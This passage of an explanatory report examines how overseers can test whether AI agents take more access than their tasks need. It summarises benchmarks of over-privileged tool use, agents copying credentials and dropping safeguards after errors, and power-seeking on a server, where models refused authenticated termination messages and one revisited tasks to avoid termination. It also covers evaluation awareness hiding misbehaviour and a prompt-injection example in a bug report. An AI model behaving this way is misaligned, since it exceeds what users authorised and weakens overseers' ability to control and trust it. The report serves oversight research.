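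Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts a method by the statistician Abraham Wald, which updates a score after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the overseer knows that the full plan succeeds 90% of the time and wants to test whether the variant's rate is 90% or 70%. Each success adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 to the score, and each failure adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10. If the overseer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a 90% variant and a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a 70% one, the test rejects the variant when the score reaches 2.77 and accepts it at −1.56. Three failures in a row are enough to reject it, and seven successes in a row to accept it. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 12 runs on average, compared with about 20 for a test of fixed length. Both are far below 62, mainly because the full plan's success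 rate is already known.

The overseer can't get the same saving by running an ordinary test and stopping when the result looks good, because every extra look at the data is another chance to be misled. Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez (2023), in *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis*, explain that researchers have to plan such looks in advance and increase the sample size to allow for them.

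Few overseers will need over a thousand runs. To judge the plan as a whole, they only have to compare the full plan with the minimal variant, which takes 124 runs, 62 for each version. Testing permissions separately is useful mainly for finding out which ones the agent needs. If the variant is a fixed script, such as one database query and a saved file, it should produce the same report from the same data every time, so chance hardly matters.

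### Checking that the task is still possible

A failed restricted run doesn't prove that the agent needed the missing permission, and neither does a failed attempt to replan. Shi and colleagues note that the agent may have run out of time or failed for an unrelated reason, so the overseer needs another way to tell whether the task is possible under the restrictions.

*Permission Denied* shows how to do this with the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark that includes a reference solution for each task. The researchers replayed each solution under their strictest policy, which limited network access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Fifty solutions still worked. For 32 other tasks, the researchers wrote new solutions that obeyed the policy. For example, one original solution downloaded a statistics package from a blocked site,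 and the new one got it from a permitted mirror. In total, 82 tasks had a *solvability witness*, meaning at least one solution known to pass under the policy.

The descriptions of the other seven tasks conflicted with the policy. Six required changes to parts of the file system that were now read-only, and the seventh needed a file that was available only from a blocked site. For tasks like these, the description is much stronger evidence that the access is necessary than a series of failed attempts would be.

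Even on the 82 tasks that were certainly possible, the 12 agents' success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1% under the strict policy. Nearly all the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, and agents hardly ever gave up early. The researchers also ran one agent 100 times per condition on the task of training an image classifier. Its success rate fell from 90% to 29%, although a solution existed. An overseer who tried the restricted version once would have a 71% chance of seeing it fail. Nine attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success, since 0.71⁹ is about 0.05. Showing that a task is possible therefore takes far fewer runs than showing that the restricted version is equally reliable.

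On another task, the agent succeeded 84% of the time with and without the restrictions, but the median cost of a run almost tripled with them, mostly because the agent built its own replacements for tools it couldn't install. A pass/fail test would not show this. If the overseer's list of gains includes computing time, the restricted version could give the agent fewer permissions but more computing time, so the overseer should score both versions again after the runs.

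### Why the tests have to be independent

The agent or rule under review must not define what counts as success. Shi and colleagues point out that if a rule's definition of the task included the upload, every run without the upload would fail. The sales agent could do the same by writing a test that requires customers' names in the report. It's safest to write the tests from the user's request before anyone sees the plan.

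Independent tests can still be too strict. In *Permission Denied*, five of the benchmark's tests demanded details the task had never required, such as putting a tool in a particular folder. Agents without administrator rights had to put it elsewhere. On a task to build the database program SQLite, the success rate under the strict policy was 0% with the original test and 80.6% with a corrected one. With the original test, an overseer would have concluded that the agent needed administrator rights. The researchers changed the tests only to accept other valid locations, and they kept the comparison fair by using the corrected tests at every level of restriction.

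Tests can also be too narrow. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) argues that if every test case meets some safety condition, the results can't show what happens when the condition isn't met. Its example is a home robot that may share a camera stream only if the resident consents. If the resident consents in every test, a version that never checks for consent gets the same score as one that always checks. The remedy is to add matched cases where the request is identical but the resident has refused.

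The same problem can hide the fact that a stripped-down plan has lost a safeguard. Suppose the sales plan checks that the report's recipient still works for the company. A version without this check passes every test until one includes a recipient who has left.

### Tasks that can't run twice or have no tests

Some tasks, such as paying an invoice or emailing a customer, have effects that nobody can undo. For these, the overseer can run both versions on copies of the real systems, using a duplicate database and a mail server that delivers nothing. The test is only as reliable as the copies. *PRISM* warns that its simulated tools returned a narrower range of results than real ones, so a reduced set of tools may look more adequate in testing than it is.

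When a task recurs, both plans can be tested on past data. Running each plan for a weekly sales report 62 times live would take more than two years, but in an afternoon both could run on copies of the data from 62 past weeks. Those weeks would probably include returns, foreign sales and other complications that a single week might not.

Other tasks depend on how people respond, and a company can't negotiate the same contract twice with the same supplier. If failure would do little harm and could be reversed, the overseer can try the minimal variant first and grant more access only if it fails. If failure would be serious, the overseer has to judge the plans without evidence from a trial run.

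When a task has no tests, a language model can compare the results. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. One skill was supposed to chart a user's working sessions, but also sent the report to someone on Telegram. SkillScope runs a task with the suspicious action, then disables the action and runs the task again in an isolated environment. A judge model reads the records of both runs and decides whether the second run kept the steps and effects the task required and still met the user's goal, even if its output differs from the first.

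On 200 skills that people had labelled, 93.5% of the actions that SkillScope flagged as over-privileged for a given task really were, and it found 93.1% of all such cases. These figures also include actions that the user's request didn't authorise, so they don't measure judgements of necessity alone. When Wu and colleagues had the model judge necessity without seeing any runs, F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 94.5% to 79.2% for whole skills.

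As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised fewer false alarms than the default, GPT-5.1, but found only 87.2% of the cases. Wu and colleagues suspect that it sometimes rejected a second run over differences in wording or minor details. A judge that does this makes unnecessary access look necessary, so its instructions should specify which differences the user would care about.

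## How often agents take more than the task needs

Producing and testing a minimal variant takes work, so an overseer will want to know how often it is likely to reveal excess. Published rates of excess for individual models range from 0% to over 60%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers define the minimum and what they count as exceeding it.

### Broader tools than the task needs

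Yang and colleagues' benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios. Each gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three narrow and three broad, any one of which is enough to complete the task. The agent has up to five turns. Calls to narrow tools can fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error, and the agent can then retry, switch to another narrow tool or move to a broad one. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

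Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The totals below combine the results for the benchmark's five types of risk.

| Model | Over-privileged scenarios |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
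| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% |

Across all models, agents most often used a tool with more authority than they needed, such as administrator access (38% of the scenarios that offered one), or a tool that skipped a validation or approval step (34%). They were least likely to use a tool that affected more users or systems than the task involved (16%). But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 went wrong most often with tools whose effects last longer than the task requires, like the permanent credential in the sales plan.

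Failures made over-privilege much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios (0.9% of the total), but it moved to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. At most 526 scenarios got as far as a second narrow tool, so it moved to a broad tool in at least 6.7% of those.

Switching to the broad tool after two connection errors is easier to excuse than starting with it, because the agent has some reason to expect a third error. But a connection error is not evidence that narrow access is insufficient. If a query to the sales table times out, the agent should try again later, since it still doesn't need access to the whole data warehouse.

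Failures can also lead agents to drop safeguards. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) caused failures in protective tools, such as one that scans a file before the agent uploads it. Agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the failures were random. An overseer who approved the original plan should therefore review it again if the agent changes it after an error.

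ToolPrivBench offers only six tools at a time. Li and colleagues made the choice harder in FORTIS, which has 20 skills and about 60 tools in each of three areas: email, online shopping and files. It consists of two tests:

- **Choosing a skill (600 requests):** The model reads a short description of each skill and picks one. The minimum is the skill with the lowest privilege level that can handle the request.
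- **Choosing tools (1,543 requests):** The model receives a suitable skill, including its written limits, and picks from all the tools in that area. The minimum is a labelled set of tools that ranks as low as possible on the scale described earlier.

The ten models never see the privilege levels, and they only name their choices without running anything. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of skill choices and 45.2% to 66.6% of tool choices, but these rates include both choosing more than the task needs and giving no usable answer. The table separates the two for five of the models' tool choices. It also shows how often each model chose too little, which Li and colleagues don't count as a failure.

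| Model | Too much | No usable answer | Too little | Exactly the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.8% | 22.8% | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 14.6% | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.2% | 0.2% | 26.5% | 26.1% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 45.0% | 0.2% | 28.9% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.2% | 0.0% | 21.9% | 16.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest fail rate of the ten models, 66.6%, but it was the least likely to choose more than the task needed. The rate of such excess, which is the relevant figure for an overseer concerned with it, ranged from 43.8% to 61.2% across the models. Li and colleagues write that the models' failures always lean towards more privilege, but this is partly a result of the scoring, since all ten models also chose too few tools on 17% to 29% of requests.

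Even 43.8% is probably too high. Li and colleagues count a tool choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the labelled set, whatever that tool's level. For example, if the labelled set contains only a tool for reading one message, a model that also picks a tool for listing folder names counts as over-privileged, even though listing names is the lowest level. A model can also be marked down when a task has several equally narrow solutions and it picks one that differs from the label.

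### Actions outside the authorised scope

Qu and colleagues count only actions that the user didn't authorise. Their OverEager-Bench has 500 scenarios, each with traps such as a backup of live credentials in a folder that the agent has to tidy. After each run, fixed rules check the agent's actions and files for unauthorised actions. Over about 7,500 runs with four coding agents and six underlying models, the average rate of unauthorised behaviour was 10.8%. When people rechecked 50 runs, they found no missed cases but disagreed with about a quarter of the flags. All of those false alarms came from one type of scenario.

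When Qu and colleagues removed the statement of authorised scope, the rate of overreach rose from 0.0% to 17.1% for Claude Code running GLM-4.6, another company's model, on 76 hand-picked scenarios. With Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate on those scenarios rose from 3.9% to 15.8%. In the full benchmark, where the wording, files and distractions also varied, removing the statement added only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. Stating the authorised scope is still worthwhile, but the average benefit is probably much smaller than 17 percentage points.

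The software around the model affected how often agents overstepped more than the choice of model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, 10.4% inside Gemini CLI, 5.4% inside Codex CLI and 1.1% inside OpenHands. OpenHands asks before continuing, while the other three are more permissive by default.

A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a higher average rate and almost the opposite ranking. It ran four coding agents with five models each, 500 times per pairing. The agents were overeager in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, with rates from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. In one scenario, the user asked for a database migration, and all four agents copied live credentials into files when they could have referred to them by a variable name.

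The 19.51% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work, and Qu and colleagues call it an elicitation rate. Their method differs from the earlier benchmark in three ways that can raise it:

- **Sampling:** After covering every type of scenario at least 15 times, the system spends the remaining runs mainly on types that have caught the agent before.
- **Pressure:** Each scenario includes one or two extra nudges towards overstepping, in the prompt or in the files.
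- **Scoring:** A run also counts as overeager if the agent adds or deletes any file without a request, even if the user would have been happy with the change.

OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first benchmark and the highest in the second. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rate went from 1.1% to 42.8%. The scoring rule may explain much of the increase, because a single leftover file is enough for a flag. The trigger rate stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests the steered sampling contributed less. The two studies used different settings and some different model versions, so neither shows which agent is safest.

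### Power-seeking on a Linux server

Azarm and colleagues looked for a narrower kind of excess in SysAdmin, released in July 2026. They again took what the task needs as the minimum, but counted an action beyond it only if it fit one of five categories: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment, and concealment. For example, an agent that has to make a server accept only key-based logins might also add its own key to the administrator's account.

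Each of seven models worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in total. The conditions differed in whether the prompt threatened to terminate the model if its pass rate fell below 70%, and whether it warned that someone would review the work for shortcuts. An AI judge then read the commands and the model's written thoughts, and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%.

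Two human reviewers read all 51 and upheld 40. To correct the rates for the judge's mistakes, Azarm and colleagues used a standard formula:

corrected rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of tasks that the judge flagged, q₀ is the share of harmless tasks that it correctly passed, and q₁ is the share of power-seeking tasks that it correctly flagged. They set q₀ = 2,749/2,760 = 0.996 and q₁ = 1. Over all the tasks this gives

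(0.0182 + 0.996 − 1) / 0.996 ≈ 1.43%

which is simply 40 out of 2,800. The corrected rates for individual models were as follows.

| Model | Corrected power-seeking rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate works out to about 22 of its 400 tasks, more than half of all the upheld cases. Azarm and colleagues attribute part of that to hallucination. The other six models average 0.7%.

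The assumption that the judge missed nothing (q₁ = 1) is harder to defend. The reviewers read a random sample of 51 of the 2,749 unflagged tasks and agreed with the judge on every one. They then read an unreported number of additional tasks with the same result, and assumed that the rest were harmless too. Finding no misses in 51 tasks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 5.7%, or about 157 missed cases, nearly four times as many as the reviewers confirmed. The additional reading lowers this limit by an unknown amount.

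The rates also depend on what the judge ignored. To curb the over-flagging described earlier, Azarm and colleagues tuned it to ignore unneeded privilege escalation that was standard practice, such as running a command as administrator. They acknowledge that counting these cases would give an upper bound on power-seeking. They also excluded refusals to stop from the score. When a message with the correct security code told the model to abandon its task, GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts. Opus's stated reason was that the message was an attempt to trick it. That suspicion is not absurd, but Azarm and colleagues' own definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination.

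To check the judge, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist after a termination signal. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs. This shows that the judge can recognise blatant power-seeking, but it would be more likely to miss subtle cases.

### Why the rates differ so much

The four benchmarks would score the same behaviour in the sales job differently.

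| What the agent does | ToolPrivBench | FORTIS | OverEager-Bench | SysAdmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a permitted whole-warehouse tool when a sales-table tool would do | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
| Also selects a tool that only lists folder names | Doesn't count | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Creates a permanent account for itself, unprompted | Counts if a narrower tool would do | Counts | Counts | Counts |

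An agent that always did the first of these and never the third could score close to 100% on ToolPrivBench and close to 0% on SysAdmin. The check would find excess in every plan from that agent, so the tool-choice benchmarks come closer to the right definition of excess for this check.

The benchmarks also test different situations. Half of the tools in ToolPrivBench are broad, so an agent choosing at random would start with a broad one 50% of the time. Many of the FORTIS requests are deliberately ambiguous, and OverEager-Bench includes a scenario only if a scripted careless agent falls into more of its traps than a cautious one. None of these benchmarks is a random sample of real work, so a 30% rate on ToolPrivBench doesn't mean that 30% of the plans an overseer reviews take more than the task needs.

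All these figures also count incidents without measuring their size. In FORTIS, an agent adds one to the total whether it takes one unnecessary folder listing or the whole warehouse. Measuring how much an agent usually takes would require scoring B(p) − B(m) for each plan, which none of these studies does.

### What the rates suggest about the cause

Convenience has the clearest support of the three possible causes of excess, ahead of misjudged scope and pursuit of the gain itself. In FORTIS, narrow tools usually need more details than broad ones, such as the exact folder or account. Gemini 3 Flash failed on 4.5% of straightforward tool choices, but on 97.8% of those where a broader tool was easier to call. All ten models failed on at least 75% of requests of this second kind. The escalation after connection errors in ToolPrivBench also fits this explanation, since a different tool looks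 like the quickest way past a failure.

Agents also seem to misjudge scope often. The FORTIS models failed on 3.3% to 16.7% of skill choices when the request made the required authority fairly explicit, but on 75.3% to 87.3% when the wording hinted at a wider scope than the request needed. In OverEager-Bench, agents likewise overstepped more often when they weren't told what the user had authorised.

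There is much less evidence that these agents wanted the gain itself. If self-preservation were a strong motive, the threat of termination in SysAdmin should have produced more power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with the threat alone and 14 of 700 with neither the threat nor the warning. These numbers are too small to show that the threat reduced power-seeking, but there is no sign that the threat increased it. Claude Opus 4.6 did sometimes return to earlier failed tasks to lift its pass rate above 70%, and it said openly that it did this to avoid termination.

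Task difficulty had a clearer effect than the threat. The rate of flagged power-seeking rose from 1.0% on tasks that took five or fewer turns to 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20. This resembles the effect of failed tool calls, although some of the increase may come from Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinating more on long tasks.

The influence of the surrounding software is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of overstepping inside OpenHands was only 1.1% in the first benchmark. This is some evidence against a steady preference for extra access, which would presumably lead the model to overstep in any coding agent. But software that asks permission first could also prevent a model from acting on such a preference.

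Training models to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. Both became far more likely to refuse harmful tasks, but over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes sense if models choose these tools mostly for convenience, because checking a calendar doesn't look harmful. Training aimed at tool choice worked better.

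An overseer should therefore expect most excess to come from convenience or misjudged scope, and should check plans most carefully when they follow a vague request or a failed attempt. Power-seeking is rarer but still matters at scale. At a rate of 0.7% per task, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a week would seek power in about seven of them.

### Newer models and evaluation awareness

The models in these benchmarks are older than those now in use. FORTIS includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. GPT-5.5 chose too many tools slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did, so newer models don't necessarily take less.

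OpenAI's own tests show large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On workplace tasks, where possible mistakes include sharing a dashboard too broadly, OpenAI found that unintended outcomes were 89% rarer with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 74.7% rarer than with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the GPT-6.2 models took even fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. However, relative reductions don't show the actual rates, since a fall of 89% could be from 50% to 5.5% or from 2% to about 0.2%.

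These results may also be partly due to *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model would take too much in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and never takes too much in those. Its measured rate would be 0.2 × 10% = 2%. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. Better test results therefore can't show on their own that a model would take less in real work.

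Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo's view that, given the higher rates of awareness, low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, cautioning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be interpreted alongside the findings on awareness.

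Models may take less when they suspect a test, which makes low rates less reliable than high ones. A model that chose too many tools on half of the FORTIS requests was evidently not hiding the habit from its testers, but the low rates in SysAdmin could partly reflect such hiding. Azarm and colleagues made the server realistic and read the transcripts for signs that models suspected a test, though transcripts can reveal only the suspicions that a model writes down.

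An overseer can better estimate how often a particular agent takes more than the task needs by checking plans the agent has already submitted in ordinary work, because the agent had less reason to suspect a test when it wrote them. If the overseer draws 50 of these plans at random and finds a leaner version that works for 10 of them, at least 20% of the sample contained excess.

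## Deciding whether the extra is justified

Once a leaner plan has passed its tests, the overseer knows that the agent requested more than it needed, but still has to decide what to do about the extra. Some of it may be useful, and its size may depend on which of several leaner plans the overseer used for the comparison.

### When a task has more than one minimum

Defining the minimal variant as the plan with the lowest side benefit assumes that someone can tell which of two plans has less. Xu shows why this can be impossible. A set of permissions is minimal if it is enough for the task and no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. Suppose a task has two minimal sets, A and B, that allow different operations. Neither can allow everything the other does, because it would then not be minimal, so each allows something the other doesn't. Since either set is enough for the task,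 the task doesn't need any operation that only one of them allows.

Such tasks are much rarer in Google's tables (3.2%), which divide permissions more finely, than in Microsoft Graph's (about 30%). Xu built the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these rates don't show how often a working agent meets the problem. Minimal sets for the same task can differ widely in how many operations they allow. For editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one allows 6 and another 265.

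In another of Xu's examples, an agent has to manage a company's application registrations, the records that let programs connect to its Microsoft systems. Two options are minimal:

| | One permission to read and change applications | Permission to create registrations, plus read access to the directory |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 243 | 297 |
| Operations that change something | 153 | 20 |

With its usual objective, MiniScope's integer program would choose the single permission, and the overseer would not see the pair, which has 133 fewer ways to change something. If the objective counted only ways to change something, it would choose the pair.

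A ranked scale can also hide the choice. Microsoft's levels are equal for 67.4% and 74.4% of such pairs of minima in Graph's two main modes, so the choice between them depends on the tie-break rule. If both options above had the same level, FORTIS's tie-break on the number of tools would favour the single permission.

Neither option is safer in every respect. A company that fears corrupted records should prefer the pair, but a company that fears leaks might prefer the single permission, which allows 90 read-only operations, while the pair allows 277. Companies can't rely on agents to make this choice well. When Xu asked six leading models to pick the option with the least additional authority, they picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the model's pick on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one.

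If the agent's proposal is one of the minima, the agent hasn't taken too much. The overseer may still prefer another minimum, but that is a choice between risks. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request. If software has to choose, its rule should at least be explicit. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines the minimum as the smallest sufficient set of tools, and breaks ties in favour of the set that reaches fewer categories of personal data.

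### How much task value to give up

The tolerance ε is also a choice. Suppose the agent's plan delivers a correct sales report every Monday, and the stripped-down plan does so on 98% of Mondays, missing about one report a year. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the stripped-down plan qualifies as the minimal variant, so the 38 extra compute-hours, the permanent credential and the other extras all count as excess. A stripped-down plan that delivers on only 85% of Mondays, missing about eight reports a year, wouldn't qualify. With a tolerance of 1 point, neither stripped-down plan would qualify, and with 20 points both would.

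However, the 85% result doesn't justify the agent's whole plan. Suppose the eight missed reports all fall in weeks with foreign sales, which need exchange rates. Adding the exchange-rate table to the stripped-down plan would fix them without giving the agent a permanent credential or access to customer records. The 15-point shortfall is then a reason to grant one more table, but an overseer who compares only the two original plans would miss that option.

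The slack in earlier work on side effects is also a relative tolerance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) measures it from the best expected result on the main task. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who will accept a journey at most 20% slower than the fastest one, and contrasts this with stating how good the result should be.

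A stated requirement is often safer for the check than a tolerance relative to the agent's own proposal. With a relative tolerance, the agent can add a feature nobody requested, score higher, and push leaner plans out of range. A requirement such as "a correct report on at least 50 Mondays a year" stays the same whatever the agent proposes. The 98% plan meets it with about 51 correct reports, while the 85% plan falls short with about 44.

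The tolerance should cover cost as well as success. In *Permission Denied*, the strictest policy lowered Grok 4.5's success rate by 7.1 points but raised its average cost per task by 167.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18.0 points, but its cost rose by only 16.0%. An overseer willing to lose 10 points of success would accept the restrictions for Grok and reject them for Luna. An overseer whose only limit was a 50% rise in cost would do the opposite. It makes sense to set both limits before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose them to get a preferred verdict.

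### Spare capacity and likely needs

Some memory that looks unnecessary based on average use can be essential for a moment, so the minimal variant needs enough for its peak. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured a coding task that used 264 MB on average and 4,060 MB at its peak, 15.4 times as much. Such bursts lasted one or two seconds. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found peaks of 2 to 4 times the average in its coding tasks, and almost no gap in tasks that searched documents or the web.

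People also request more capacity than they need. *Autopilot* (Findeisen, Świderski and colleagues, 2020) explains that operators do this because cloud systems may slow down or kill a job that exceeds its limit. Google responded by having software set the limits. An agent that requests extra capacity may likewise only be cautious.

Recovery from errors needs spare capacity too, and the overseer can estimate how much. If each attempt at the sales report takes 2 compute-hours and succeeds 90% of the time, three attempts take 6 hours, and all three fail once in 1,000 weeks if failures are independent. The agent's 40 hours would allow 20 attempts. Retries therefore justify 4 of the 38 extra hours, and the other 34 are still excess.

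Access is harder to judge when the agent takes it for work it expects to do soon. When a user asks a banking agent for a balance, it may also fetch recent transactions in case the user asks about them next. Zhang and colleagues had people rate 340 such unnecessary calls. The raters wanted 11.8% of the calls, were neutral about 17.0%, and didn't want 71.2%. They wanted 15.6% of the calls that followed vague requests and none that followed precise ones, though there were only 30 of the latter. Anticipating the user's needs is sometimes helpful, but it's a weak general justification for extra access.

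Zhang and colleagues model an agent's choice of tools with a standard rule for weighing two kinds of error, which an overseer can also use. Let θ be the probability that the task needs an item, c⁻ the cost of withholding it when the task needs it, and c⁺ the cost of granting it when the task doesn't. Withholding has an expected cost of θc⁻, and granting has an expected cost of (1 − θ)c⁺. The overseer should grant the item if

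θ > c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺)

Suppose the sales report needs exchange rates on 15% of Mondays, and a missed report is 10 times as bad as unnecessary access to the exchange-rate table. The overseer should grant the table, because 15% is above the threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. But if the agent could request the table during the run and receive it within minutes, withholding it would do much less harm. If a missed report and unnecessary access were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and it would be better to wait until the agent needs the table.

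### Elastic least privilege

While an agent works, the access its task needs can rise, fall or become incomparable with what the agent had before (Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*). For instance, a coding agent needs new access when it moves from testing its code to publishing it, even if nothing about the agent has changed. A minimal variant written at the start may therefore include too little or too much access later.

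*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, from October 2026, proposes a system in which larger increases in authority meet more resistance. The agent always holds a small baseline. Its owner sets an envelope within which it can request more, and the organisation sets a ceiling of combinations that no agent may hold. Each increase expires after a set time and draws on a budget that refills gradually. The cost per minute is

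s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum runs over everything the agent holds above its baseline. The weight w could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent has already assembled. In the paper's example, the forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to affect the outside world. With one of the three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

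Suppose a coding agent has read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, and has to repair a public project. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission lets the agent affect the outside world, so the rate rises to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12, or 14 with the surcharge for a second request. An agent that reads for 6 minutes and then holds both permissions for another 6 uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Requesting both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. Because the agent can see these rates, it has a reason to request write access late and give it up early, provided that its instructions or training make it care about the budget.

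In a second example, a bug report contains hidden instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. With a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 a minute, the agent gets access to eight private projects before the system refuses a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight. The ceiling blocks publication throughout, even after the agent loses access, because it may still remember what it read.

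Both examples come from a simulation with illustrative settings, and the prices are arbitrary. The budget limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but it doesn't directly limit harm. Even with brief access, an agent can copy a customer table in seconds. The proposal therefore recommends putting authority under the ceiling if its misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use.

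It also depends on agents responding to the prices. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested part of this by adding a privilege class and a cost to each tool's description in ToolPrivBench. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points across eight models. On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a broad tool until the agent had tried the narrow ones. No test condition enforced a budget.

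### How often a flag is right

A check that rarely raises a false alarm can still be wrong most of the time, if few plans contain excess. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that this limits software for detecting break-ins. Suppose a check catches every excess. If b is the share of plans with excess and f is the rate of false alarms on the others, then

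share of flags that are right = b / (b + f × (1 − b))

Shi and colleagues measured f = 3.5% for Aletheia. At that rate, if 2% of 1,000 plans contain excess, the check flags all 20 of them and about 34 of the other 980, so 37% of its flags are right. If 30% contain excess, it flags all 300 and about 25 of the other 700, so 92% of its flags are right. Both base rates are plausible. Agents in Qu and colleagues' first benchmark overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs inside OpenHands, and six of Yang and colleagues' eleven models took too much in over 30% of scenarios.

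The 3.5% is uncertain because it comes from only 85 harmless rules. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 10%. At a base rate of 2%, the share of flags that are correct could therefore be as low as 17% or as high as 74%.

Other checks raise many more false alarms. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), a model reads the user's request and lists the tools, details and order of steps that the task should need. Ordinary code then flags any call that departs from the list. The audit is meant to catch agents hijacked by hidden instructions, but on recorded runs of an older agent it also flagged 40% of harmless tasks. A second model then reviewed the flagged calls, clearing 22% to 25% of the harmless ones and none of the more than 200 harmful ones. In a looser version of the audit, this review cut the share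 of harmless tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%.

If a check for excess had these false-alarm rates and still caught everything, its flags would be right this often:

| False-alarm rate | 2% of plans have excess | 10% have excess | 30% have excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 37% | 76% | 92% |
| 21.1% | 9% | 34% | 67% |
| 40% | 5% | 22% | 52% |

A second test with the same 3.5% false-alarm rate, and with errors independent of the first test's, would raise the 37% to 94%. Repeating the first test wouldn't achieve this if the false alarm comes from a gap in the test, such as sample weeks with no foreign sales.

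How reliable a flag has to be depends on what the overseer does with it. If the flag is wrong, replacing the plan with a leaner one that has passed its tests does little harm, as long as the overseer can quickly restore any access this removed. A 37% chance that the flag is right may be enough for that, but not for retraining the agent or withdrawing it from use.

### Choosing a response

If the task itself is acceptable, the overseer can go through the excess item by item and choose one of four responses.

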